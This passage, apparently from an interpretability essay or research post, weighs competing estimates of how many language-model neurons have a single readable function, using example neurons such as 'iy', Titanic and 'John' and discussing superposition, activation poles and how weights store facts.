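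Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent concern different things, and both could be right, since a model could have mostly readable neurons and mostly unexplained weights. A researcher can know that a neuron in a large model fires for Colorado without knowing how its thousands of input weights detect Colorado, or why the model used the neuron in one answer and not in another. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights in a small, ordinarily trained model, only 0.4 percent had a description that held up on new text.

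All the reports that neurons are interpretable come from people who proposed or developed the idea, though they work at three separate organisations. inneratom-ai has announced an independent labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

### What counts as one job

The two sides mostly agree on what particular neurons respond to, and differ over how to count it:

| Neuron | Why it can look mixed | Why it can count as having one job |
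|---|---|---|
| "iy" | Fires on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" | Grew there through "diy" |
| Titanic | Also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines | The weak firings concern related things |
| "John" | Fires for a password cracker and a Gospel writer | Adds the same name in both cases |

Whether the "iy" neuron represents one concept depends on how broad a concept may be. Cammarata mentions a similar neuron for closely related idioms in two languages, which one person would count as one thing and another as two. He thinks little depends on the answer, and that why things share a neuron matters more. This seems right for predicting a network's behaviour. If related things share neurons, someone who knows a neuron's main function can guess its other functions, which is impossible with arbitrary mixtures.

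The interpretability of the Titanic neuron depends on its weak activations, which can outweigh the strong ones in total because there are so many of them. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on one token in 10,000 and at strength 0.5 on one token in ten. Its mean squared activation is then 0.01 from the strong firings and 0.025 from the weak ones, so an accurate label for the strong firings would cover less than a third of the neuron's squared activity. Whether the rest matters depends on whether the weak contributions of many neurons cancel out or add up. The removal experiment suggests that they mostly cancel out, except possibly for rare facts.

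Whether the "John" neuron is interpretable depends on whether we judge it by what makes it fire or by what it adds to the output. An alarm for password crackers needs a neuron that fires on only one kind of input, and this one would raise false alarms on every Bible passage about John. But its output is enough for someone who wants to know why the model wrote "John". Most of the arguments for mixed neurons are about how many features should make a neuron fire, so a low count of neurons with mixed outputs doesn't directly contradict them.

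### Which arguments for mixing survive

The cross-entropy argument fits coherent neurons well, because it implies that features are more likely to share a neuron if they predict similar next tokens. If a network has no room for a separate neuron for each kind of car, for example, we would expect it to have one neuron for all kinds.

Superposition explains less well what single neurons respond to. In the theory's simplest form, features can share a neuron as long as they rarely occur together. Most pairs of features rarely do, so most neurons should respond to arbitrary mixtures, like the cat and car neuron. If only a few percent of neurons are like that, the theory fails to describe most neurons. The toy model does allow for less arbitrary mixtures, because networks with very limited capacity merged features that tend to occur together, and the result would look like one broader concept.

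Neurons that each represent a single concept make superposition more likely in the residual stream. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons that write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. If most of these neurons add a different concept, the stream has to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Neurons in the next layer have to pick out their inputs from these overlapping directions.

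Accidental sharing is harder to rule out than the 90 percent figure suggests, because that figure counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately. In the theory of Lecomte and colleagues, two unrelated features stay on one neuron when they have opposite signs. Each pole of that neuron represents only one feature, so both would count as clean. Poles may be the better unit for reading a network, since positive and negative activations have opposite effects. But to judge whether training gives each feature its own neuron, one would want to know how often a neuron's two poles represent unrelated features.

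The storage argument doesn't depend on how interpretable neurons are. Even if a model assembles facts from interpretable neurons for related concepts, the weights connecting a name to those neurons must store the arbitrary part of each fact, and neuron labels don't describe those weights.
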